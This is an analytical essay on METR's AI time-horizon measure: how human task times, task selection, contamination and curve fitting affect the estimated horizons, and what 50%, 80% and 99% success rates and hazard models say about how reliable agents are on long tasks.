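The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that tenfold growth in a year suggests AGI in about three years. Another forum post, *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, argues that most AI experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to AGI, and that basic scientific breakthroughs would have to come first. METR's results are much more relevant to some of the sceptics' beliefs than to others.

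Software tasks bear most directly on the claim that language models can't carry out long tasks, because they lose track of what they're doing or because small errors build up until the task fails. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Agents now complete some software tasks that take people many hours, so the claim is very hard to maintain for software tasks with clear goals. A few genuine successes are enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, so it doesn't matter here whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 40.

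The trend is much weaker evidence against the view that scaling is not enough. METR plots horizons against release dates, and developers changed much more than the size of their models in those years. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. A sceptic could accept the trend and still argue that reinforcement learning was one of the missing breakthroughs and that more are needed.

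The trend also doesn't settle the lidar designer's objection. METR wrote its tasks for people to start with little context, so an agent doesn't have to spend weeks learning about something unfamiliar before it can make progress. Whether AGI will arrive by 2030 depends on how long the growth lasts and how far it extends beyond software, and the chart alone doesn't establish either.

### Five checks on what the horizon measures

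Construct validity is whether a measure captures the ability people use it to measure. A spelling test may measure spelling accurately and still be a poor measure of how well someone writes. Fithian and Drew Nguyen propose five checks for a measure like METR's, which attaches an outside label, or annotation, to each task. METR's annotation is the time a human takes to complete the task.

| Check | Question for the time horizon |
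|---|---|
| Representative tasks | Does solving these tasks mean that an AI system is capable in the sense people care about? |
| One dimension of difficulty | Are one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough, or would more numbers fit much better? |
| A meaningful annotation | Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and are the measurements good? |
| Predictiveness | Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI? |
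| Comparability | Does the same multiple of the horizon mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale? |

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks pass the first three checks and test only predictiveness and comparability. Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set, and the tasks do badly on these two checks only in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI system an ability score based on its passes and failures, without converting the score into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of time. This slightly supports the broad reading, because the growth doesn't depend on every minute being right, but the scores still measure only the ability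 to do METR's tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that two models' success rates across METR's tasks have an average correlation of 0.73, so models tend to pass and fail the same ones. The correlation is still 0.40 after controlling for how long the tasks take humans, so some tasks are harder for AI models in general than their length would suggest. This is some evidence for a single, shared scale of difficulty within METR's set, though human time captures only part of it.

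Nguyen and Fithian apply their five checks to a fairly modest claim, that the horizon measures ability at software development. The horizon could pass all five checks for that claim and still fail the first for general autonomy, because tasks with stated goals don't represent work in which finding the goal is part of the job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring favours clearly defined tasks from the start.

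### From a common factor to general autonomy

Scores on different benchmarks rise together, which could make up for this gap if one underlying ability drove them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but progress on software would be a good reason to expect progress on tasks nobody had trained for only in the deep one.

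The same analysis found that one factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A smaller second factor, barely distinguishable from noise, separates Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would predict. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. The benchmarks that weigh most in the second factor include simulated office work and operating a desktop computer, which are closer to general autonomy than a science quiz is. The common factor may therefore be least reliable for the abilities most relevant to general autonomy.

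How developers train models is another reason for doubt. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, and this has driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. A general factor summarises the correlation between test scores, and Krakauer stresses that this correlation doesn't establish a single cause. He cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 language models. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than skill with new problems. The number of factors also depends on the choice of tests and models. According to the *ADELE technical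 blog*, another study found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Even if there is a real common factor, an agent's horizons could differ greatly between kinds of work. Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon on software and a ten-minute horizon on some other kind of work, and both double every four months. The two abilities would be perfectly correlated, but the second would always be about 26 months behind the first.

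*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) estimated such differences by adding human test results to the benchmark data and splitting ability into four parts. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and below human experts on abstract puzzles. The exact positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the analysis needed extra assumptions to settle on an answer. But the lead in science is also visible in the raw scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the field 81.2% and skilled generalists 22%.

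A factor computed from benchmarks also covers only what benchmarks test. Psychologists value the human general factor partly because it predicts things outside the test, such as performance at work. To make the same case for AI, researchers would need results from long, loosely specified jobs, which few benchmarks include. Epoch AI suggests the easier test of finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that the models have not trained on and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outside researchers don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills count as unusual.

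## How far do the figures depend on the human times and the statistics?

Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizons. If the people METR timed had worked at half the speed, every agent would have twice the horizon for the same performance. The doubling time would stay the same, because all the horizons would have grown by the same factor. Critics have found some errors that affect only the lengths of the horizons and others that could also change the growth rate.

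### Who the baseliners were and what METR paid them

METR recruited the people it timed on HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts at HCAST tasks, just under four for each of the 76 tasks with a measured time.

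Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that so few people, all from one social network, can't represent software engineers in general. He also objects to the pay. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so people earned more by taking longer. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person to succeed also got the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

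Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is two hours. Someone who succeeds in three hours, but isn't the fastest, earns $240 in wages and an $80 bonus, for a total of $320. Someone who succeeds in one hour and is the fastest also earns $320, from $80 in wages and $240 in bonuses. Working slowly therefore makes sense only for people who have no better use for the other two hours or don't expect to be the fastest. Some baseliners were probably in that position, so the pay may have lengthened the human times somewhat, although METR recorded their screens, which would have made it awkward to waste hours.

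METR accepts in its January 2026 note on limitations that the human times depend on who is timed. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and people who already maintain the code might be faster still. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%. METR calls these choices judgement calls and argues that it was most important to make them consistently.

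In a forum reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that if an unrepresentative sample caused a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be about five hours or 28. Witkin's objection is therefore serious for anyone who takes the hours literally, but it is much weaker against the growth. METR judges old and new models by the same human times, so slow baseliners can't explain why GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 12 hours.

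### Failed attempts

METR calculates human times from successful attempts only. The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that baseliners had both the option and an incentive to drop a task if they were making no progress, and that they mostly had to stop after eight hours.

Averaging only the successful times can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, after one hour and four hours, and the others give up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, but three of the four people worked longer than that, and a typical person would need at least four hours.

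METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. It acknowledges in its note that survival analysis, which would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, would give longer human times. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out therefore makes agents look less capable, which is the opposite of the effect slow baseliners would have.

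Because people sometimes fail, agents can also be compared with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model succeeds more often than the baseliners do. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The faster growth may come from how the new horizon is defined rather than from faster progress. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the task length at which two falling success curves cross. If the agent's log-odds of success fall by *b* per doubling of task length and the baseliners' by *c*, then moving the agent's curve one doubling to the right moves the crossing by *b* / (*b* − *c*) doublings. With a human curve 72% as steep as the agent's, the crossing moves 3.6 doublings,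 which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. At 80%, it would move five doublings, and the doubling time would be 1.4 months. The result is therefore very sensitive to how often people fail on long tasks, and some of METR's baseliners were counted as failing because they chose to stop.

### Tasks without a measured time

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, up from about 12% in the 2025 paper. Estimates are most common at the task lengths the best models have now reached. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with about four fifths of the shorter tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

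When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after asking an expert. In a March 2026 METR note, Alexander Barry measured how accurate these estimates are (METR, 2026). He used tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them, and compared the estimates with the later human times. He concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that truly takes eight hours could easily have an estimate of three hours or 20.

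Measured times are noisy too. About 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length. With four successful attempts, the factor falls to about 1.6, because fast and slow people partly balance out.

Even if the human times are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks. A task is more likely to be recorded as one of the longest if its time was overestimated, just as a student is more likely to get a top mark in an exam after some lucky guesses. Barry therefore expects METR's times for most of the longest tasks to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best agents.

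He tried two corrections. One capped all human times at eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which suggests that they weren't caused by a few extreme overestimates of human time.

The other correction, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more random error to the human times and measures how the horizons change. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding as much error as the data probably already contain raised the horizon by about 57% on average. Removing the existing error should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, reducing it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

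This assumes that removing error has the opposite effect of adding it, which nobody can check without knowing the true times. In the simulations, the same amount of added error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. For the best models, Barry can't rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, so the error may have made the latest part of the trend too steep.

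### How much a few tasks can change

In 2025, the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. METR's logistic curve smoothed over this abrupt drop and gave the model a horizon of just under an hour. Six different tasks in the two-to-four-hour range could have produced quite a different figure.

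Critics have argued that this makes the measure easy to game, even by accident. The HCAST paper describes every task. Most tasks of about this length are machine-learning problems and cybersecurity contests, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train on anyway. A developer could buy or generate training data for similar problems and pass several more tasks without improving much at other long software tasks.

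Passing a few more tasks can noticeably lengthen an agent's horizon. Fourteen tasks cover the two doublings from one hour to four, which is seven tasks per doubling. As a rough estimate, if an agent's horizon doubled for every seven more tasks it learned to pass, each extra pass would lengthen it by about 10%, and four would lengthen it by nearly half. This could easily change the order of models released a few months apart. METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. But the horizon doubled about 11 times from GPT-3.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, and a handful of lucky or well-rehearsed tasks can't account for that.

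The same calculation explains why critics could reproduce METR's trend from each model's overall score and the list of task lengths, without looking at which tasks the model passed. If tasks are spread fairly evenly over the scale, the total number of passes largely determines the horizon, so the horizon adds less information to the score than it seems to. The models still had to pass more tasks to reach longer horizons, so this doesn't make the growth false.

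Human time is also a rougher guide to difficulty among longer tasks, where today's agents sometimes fail. Without the short SWAA tasks, the straight line through the average success rates has almost the same slope but accounts for only about half of the variation instead of four fifths.

Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin matched 35 of the HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to a list of how exposed each family was. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

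Barry tested the effect by recalculating the horizons without the 34 TH1.1 tasks that have public descriptions and solutions. Most horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, and some rose. But the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and removing RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of that fall. One of those tasks is to repair a language model with scrambled embeddings. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it in half its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in all of them.

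Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model is also unusually good at other optimisation problems, so the passes may well be genuine. Even if they are, a handful of tasks account for nearly five hours of its horizon. The check also doesn't fully answer Witkin's objection, because his count of exposed tasks seems to be broader than METR's, and models could have found some solutions elsewhere.

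### Other curves through the same results

The formula for the curve matters most when an agent passes nearly everything. Barry showed this by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it fits badly if an agent fails even a few of them. In logistic regression, failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds about ten times as much to the loss as failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the whole curve flatter. There are too few long tasks to counter this effect, so the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry removed the failures on short tasks, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

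He then tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve and tested each by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results on that family. METR's formula with one slope for all models was the most accurate. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

These are some of the horizons that METR obtained for Claude Opus 4.6 from the same runs:

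| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Human times corrected for random error | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and human times corrected | 5 h 20 min |

Every change lowers the horizon, and the last brings it almost to 5.3 hours, which Cotra gives as the bottom of the published confidence interval. Including failed human attempts would raise the figures again. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since it often doubles or halves a horizon. Five to eight hours seems at least as defensible as 12 for this model, but no calculation on these tasks can determine which is right.

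Nguyen and Fithian changed a different part of the formula. They replaced its straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, which is a flexible curve. Their more elaborate version also estimates each task's difficulty separately, based on which AI systems pass it. Human time and the task's family help predict that difficulty but don't fully determine it.

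That version also accounts for agents' tendency to pass or fail a task consistently. Agents got the same result on every run for 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Those horizons are in or near the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, and some of the new horizons for these systems are outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

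The flat stretch thus makes the horizons of models from the GPT-4 era doubtful, but it doesn't explain the fast growth since. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, already above the flat stretch. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, 18 times as long, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. If its horizon is instead taken as 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is about four months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but both doubling times are much shorter than the original seven months.

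The tasks in TH1.1 stop at 30 hours, and another flat stretch could lie beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue there. If two-day and two-week tasks turned out to be about equally hard for agents, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from days to weeks.

### Why the doubling time is steadier than the hours

ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10%, even though the horizons moved much more, because METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. If every human time is too long by a factor *k*, an agent with a true horizon *h* gets a measured horizon of *k* · *h*, and:

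log₂(*k* · *h*) = log₂(*k*) + log₂(*h*)

Every point on the chart moves up by the same amount, log₂(*k*), so the slope stays the same. With *k* = 2.3, true horizons of one, two and four hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double at each step.

Such an error does change the date at which agents reach a given horizon. If METR's horizons were ten times too long, agents would be about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) behind where they seem to be. They would reach any given horizon nearly two years later than the chart shows at seven months per doubling, or about a year later at the latest update's 3.6 months.

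An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time, because it moves the later points on the chart more than the earlier ones. Suppose METR records a task of *t* minutes as *t* to the power 1.1. A one-minute task is then recorded correctly, but an eight-hour task is recorded as almost 15 hours. On the logarithmic scale, measured growth is 1.1 times too fast, so a true doubling time of 120 days appears as 109. Nearly doubling the longest human times therefore shortens the doubling time by only 9%, because the error is spread over the roughly nine doublings between one minute and eight hours.

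The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error linked to length would have to be very large to change the long-run doubling time much. METR relies on this argument in its January note.

The argument is much less reassuring about the past year or two. Suppose the human times are correct for tasks of up to four hours but double the true times for tasks of eight hours or more, where METR mostly uses estimates. An agent whose true horizon grew from four hours to eight would appear to have gone from four to 16. METR would record two doublings instead of one, so the measured doubling time would be half the true one. According to the note, Tom Cunningham, also at METR, pointed out that errors in the long estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The same problem affects the week-long horizons in the latest update.

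It isn't clear whether the overall error exaggerates or understates recent growth. Random mistakes exaggerate it by making the longest tasks look too long, while the eight-hour limit and the missing failures understate it by making long tasks look too short. Long tasks would also look too short if METR's strongest baseliners tended to take the hardest ones, because a task that takes an expert five hours might take a typical professional ten. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data, since the bias could change the doubling time.

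## What does success half the time say about reliable work?

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Few employers would leave a project to someone with that record, so the trend's relevance to general autonomy depends partly on how long a task agents can complete at higher success rates.

### Why METR uses 50%

A 50% success rate is the easiest point on the success curve to measure, because errors in the tasks affect it least. If 2% of the tasks were broken and no agent could pass them, the invented agent from earlier would see its 50% horizon fall by about 5% from 120 minutes, and its 80% horizon fall by about 12% from 24 minutes. It would have no 99% horizon, because no agent could pass 99% of the tasks at any length. 50% is also the usual reference point in item response theory, where a person's ability equals the difficulty of a question they have a 50% chance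 of answering correctly.

In its January 2026 note, METR describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Published 80% horizons are much shorter than the headline 50% ones. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, and tdo lists the previous best as 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam reads METR's 80% chart as about four hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

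Naam also discusses 80% horizons that people have extrapolated for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. His comparisons imply horizons of about six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's, but he argues that these figures far exceed what agents manage inside the two companies.

### The 99% horizon

The logistic curve gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99% success, the log-odds are 4.60. The invented agent's log-odds rise by about 0.60 each time the task length is halved, so reaching 99% takes about 7.7 halvings. Its 99% horizon is therefore about 35 seconds, compared with 120 minutes at 50%.

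That figure is an extrapolation. Hardly any of METR's tasks take close to 35 seconds, so there is little to check it against. Tasks the agent sometimes fails mainly determine the curve's shape, and that shape may not hold where failures are rare.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and a few broken ones could change the result. METR estimated in a January note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so even a perfect score on all 300 would only just support a claim of 99% reliability. If the tasks weren't diverse enough, they might also leave out the kinds of problems that make the agent fail in actual use.

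### Marcus's objection

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in May 2026 to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's result. He calls the 50% threshold arbitrary and low. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address at all. He also rejects the worry that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks, because there is still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at a threshold of 80% or 95%.

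METR addresses this kind of objection in its FAQ. It expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If so, the horizon at a higher success rate reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. The invented agent's 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below its 50% horizon, or about eight months behind at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Its 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below, or about 28 months behind.

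METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and are not fully independent, so their parallel trends are weaker evidence than they seem. Individual models can also depart from the pattern. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by only a quarter, though both differences are small enough to be noise.

The graph has some bearing on reliability, though Marcus is right that nobody has data at success rates of 95% or 99%. If the slope stays the same, each doubling of the 50% horizon nearly halves the odds of failure on every shorter task. When the invented agent's horizon grows from two hours to four, its failure rate on 24-minute tasks falls from 20% to 12%. The horizon would need to double more than five times from two hours to bring that rate down to 1%.

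### When an even chance is enough

Whether an agent that succeeds half the time is useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person two hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person does the whole job by hand if the attempt is wrong. On average, the person spends 15 minutes plus half of two hours, or 75 minutes, which saves 45 minutes. If checking took an hour, the agent would save no time. Programmers can often use automatic tests for much of the checking. Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily even though, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

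An agent needs a higher success rate to be worth using when nobody can check the result in time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data, leaving no way to restore the data when the move fails. If a mistake like that takes 100 hours to repair and the agent saves two hours each time it works, the agent has to succeed about 98% of the time to break even. METR also writes in its January note that some tasks that are hard to verify and need high reliability are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On the logistic curve, the invented agent reaches 98% on tasks of about 80 seconds.

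METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

### Why trying again helps less than it should

If the results are easy to check, a user can let the agent try again. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, and at least once in six attempts 98% of the time. These figures assume that failures are random, but most are not.

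Nguyen and Fithian found identical results on every run in 83% of cases, compared with a prediction of about 60%. The prediction is already fairly high because agents find many of the tasks very easy or very hard. An agent with a 99% chance of passing a task will get six identical results 94% of the time, but one with an even chance will do so only 3% of the time. The prediction is still too low because the curve gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. One two-hour task may use a familiar method and another may contain a trap that makes the agent fail every time, so the true chances are closer to 0% or 100% than the curve suggests.

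A task's general difficulty doesn't explain all of the agreement between runs. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty and still had to allow for extra correlation, because a particular AI system can be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

Another possible cause is that runs launched together share technical faults. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this on METR's public data by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Pairs from the same batch didn't agree noticeably more often, but the test would usually have missed a small effect.

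METR's rough thirds for GPT-5 (always passed, always failed and mixed) give an idea of what this means for retries. If the mixed tasks are taken as even chances, the success rates are:

| Attempts allowed | Even chance on every task | Always, never and mixed in equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

Retrying never gets the second agent past 67%. After three failures, there is an 89% chance that it can never do the task, so a sensible user would stop there.

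The same pattern makes agents more useful for work that recurs. A company with a weekly two-hour job can test the agent on it several times, and if the agent passes every time, it is probably much more reliable on that job than its 50% horizon suggests. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four times out of four. On TH1.1, the ordinary 50% horizon was on average 2.4 times as long as this. For the invented agent, the four-out-of-four length would be about 50 minutes, compared with only 17 minutes if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for it.

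### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that "80% success" can mean two things. It can mean that the agent has at least an 80% chance of completing a typical task of a given length, or that it completes at least 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its log-odds of success on each kind of task fall by 1.5 per doubling of task length. For a third of tasks, human time is a good guide to difficulty. Another third are as hard for the agent as tasks four times as long, and the rest are as easy as tasks a quarter as long. The 80% horizon is 63 minutes for the first group but only 32 minutes for a task picked at random from all three. The 50% horizon is two hours in both cases, because the hard and easy tasks balance out.

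Jonas Moss fitted a model of this kind to METR's data in February 2026, with a random difference in difficulty for each task. Zhao reports that the 80% horizon in Moss's model changes by about a factor of ten depending on which meaning is used, so the published 80% figures are hard to use without knowing which one applies. METR's figures are closer to the second meaning, because METR fits its curve to the average over all its tasks. Someone who can recognise in advance which jobs suit the agent could therefore trust it with longer ones.

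### Do small errors compound?

Many sceptics doubt that agents can become reliable on long tasks, because small errors add up. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, is known for a simple version of this argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that the answer is still right after *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500.

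Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the steps an agent takes. When each step depends on the last, an agent with a small error rate can be reliable on short tasks but almost certain to fail on long ones.

The argument depends on errors being permanent, but agents can run their code, read the error message and fix the fault, and newer models repeat failed actions much less often than GPT-4 did. The formula also doesn't rule out long tasks. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps, and at 0.5%, after 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time, so steady progress in reducing errors would produce the exponential growth that METR observes.

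### A constant risk of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's failures on METR's tasks follow this pattern, with human time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is the same in every minute, the chance of success falls by the same proportion in each minute. Writing the hazard rate as λ, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is:

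S(t) = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon *h*, this has to equal one half, so λ = ln 2 / *h*. Substituting that into the formula gives:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 25% for a four-hour task and about 6% for an eight-hour task. Its chance of failing is 0.58% for each minute the task would take a human.

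If an agent's 50% horizon is 120 minutes, Ord's curve puts its chance of success on a t-minute task at 2^(−t/120). Its 80% horizon is then 120 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 39 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 104 seconds. Ord's curve predicts higher success rates than METR's on short tasks and lower ones on long tasks.

According to Zhao, Ord found that a constant hazard explained METR's original data well. In January 2026, however, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. He estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

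Ord changed his mind the following month and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He now thought that the rate declined during a task. The table compares METR's curve with a constant hazard and with a falling one, using 0.75 for κ:

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 h | 4.6 h | 6.1 h |
| 50% | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
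| 80% | 24 min | 39 min | 26 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 18 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 35 s | 104 s | 25 s |

All three give the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. With κ at 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon would be six seconds. This is another reason not to rely on any single 99% figure.

### Why the curve can't settle it

If the hazard falls as an agent works, a supervisor can increasingly safely leave it alone after a good start, but if the hazard rises, the agent needs more attention the longer it works.

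The success curve reflects both how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task and how tasks differ from each other. Suppose that the agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks, which suit it, and 30 minutes on the other half. Its risk of failure in each half hour is constant within every task. As task length rises from zero to 30 minutes of human time, average success drops from 100% to 73%. From four hours to four and a half, it drops only from 36% to 34%. The risk in each half hour seems to have fallen from 27% to less than 5%, but only because almost all the long tasks that the agent still passes are ones that suit it. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

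Zhao proved in November 2026 that for any agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces the logistic curve exactly. Some mixtures in which the hazard rises within every task also reproduce it. The invented agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is consistent with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task, and measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which is right. Hamilton's values of κ below 1 therefore don't establish that the hazard falls during a task.

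Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty *Z*, and *k* describes how the hazard changes within the task, in the same way as κ but without the mixing. With *s* as a fixed time scale, the chance of passing once is:

P(one success) = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

If the runs are independent once the task is given, the chance of passing twice is the square of this:

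P(two successes) = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

Passing a task twice is as likely as passing once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of *Z*, and so for the average over all tasks, if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. With a constant hazard (*k* = 1), passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. The more steeply the hazard rises, the closer the two task lengths are.

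The hypothetical agent passes half of its two-hour tasks on a single run. It should pass 36% of them twice in a row if the hazard is constant, and 43% if *k* is 2. METR's rough division of GPT-5's tasks into thirds implies that it would pass 42% twice in a row, which points towards a rising hazard.

Zhao's analysis of METR's run data points the same way as the example for the best models, though less clearly. No model's 95% interval lay wholly on the side of a falling hazard. In TH1, the intervals for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes lay wholly on the side of a rising hazard, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. In TH1.1, the same was true of nine of ten such models when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but of none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The result may therefore partly reflect how METR estimated the length of its longest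 tasks.

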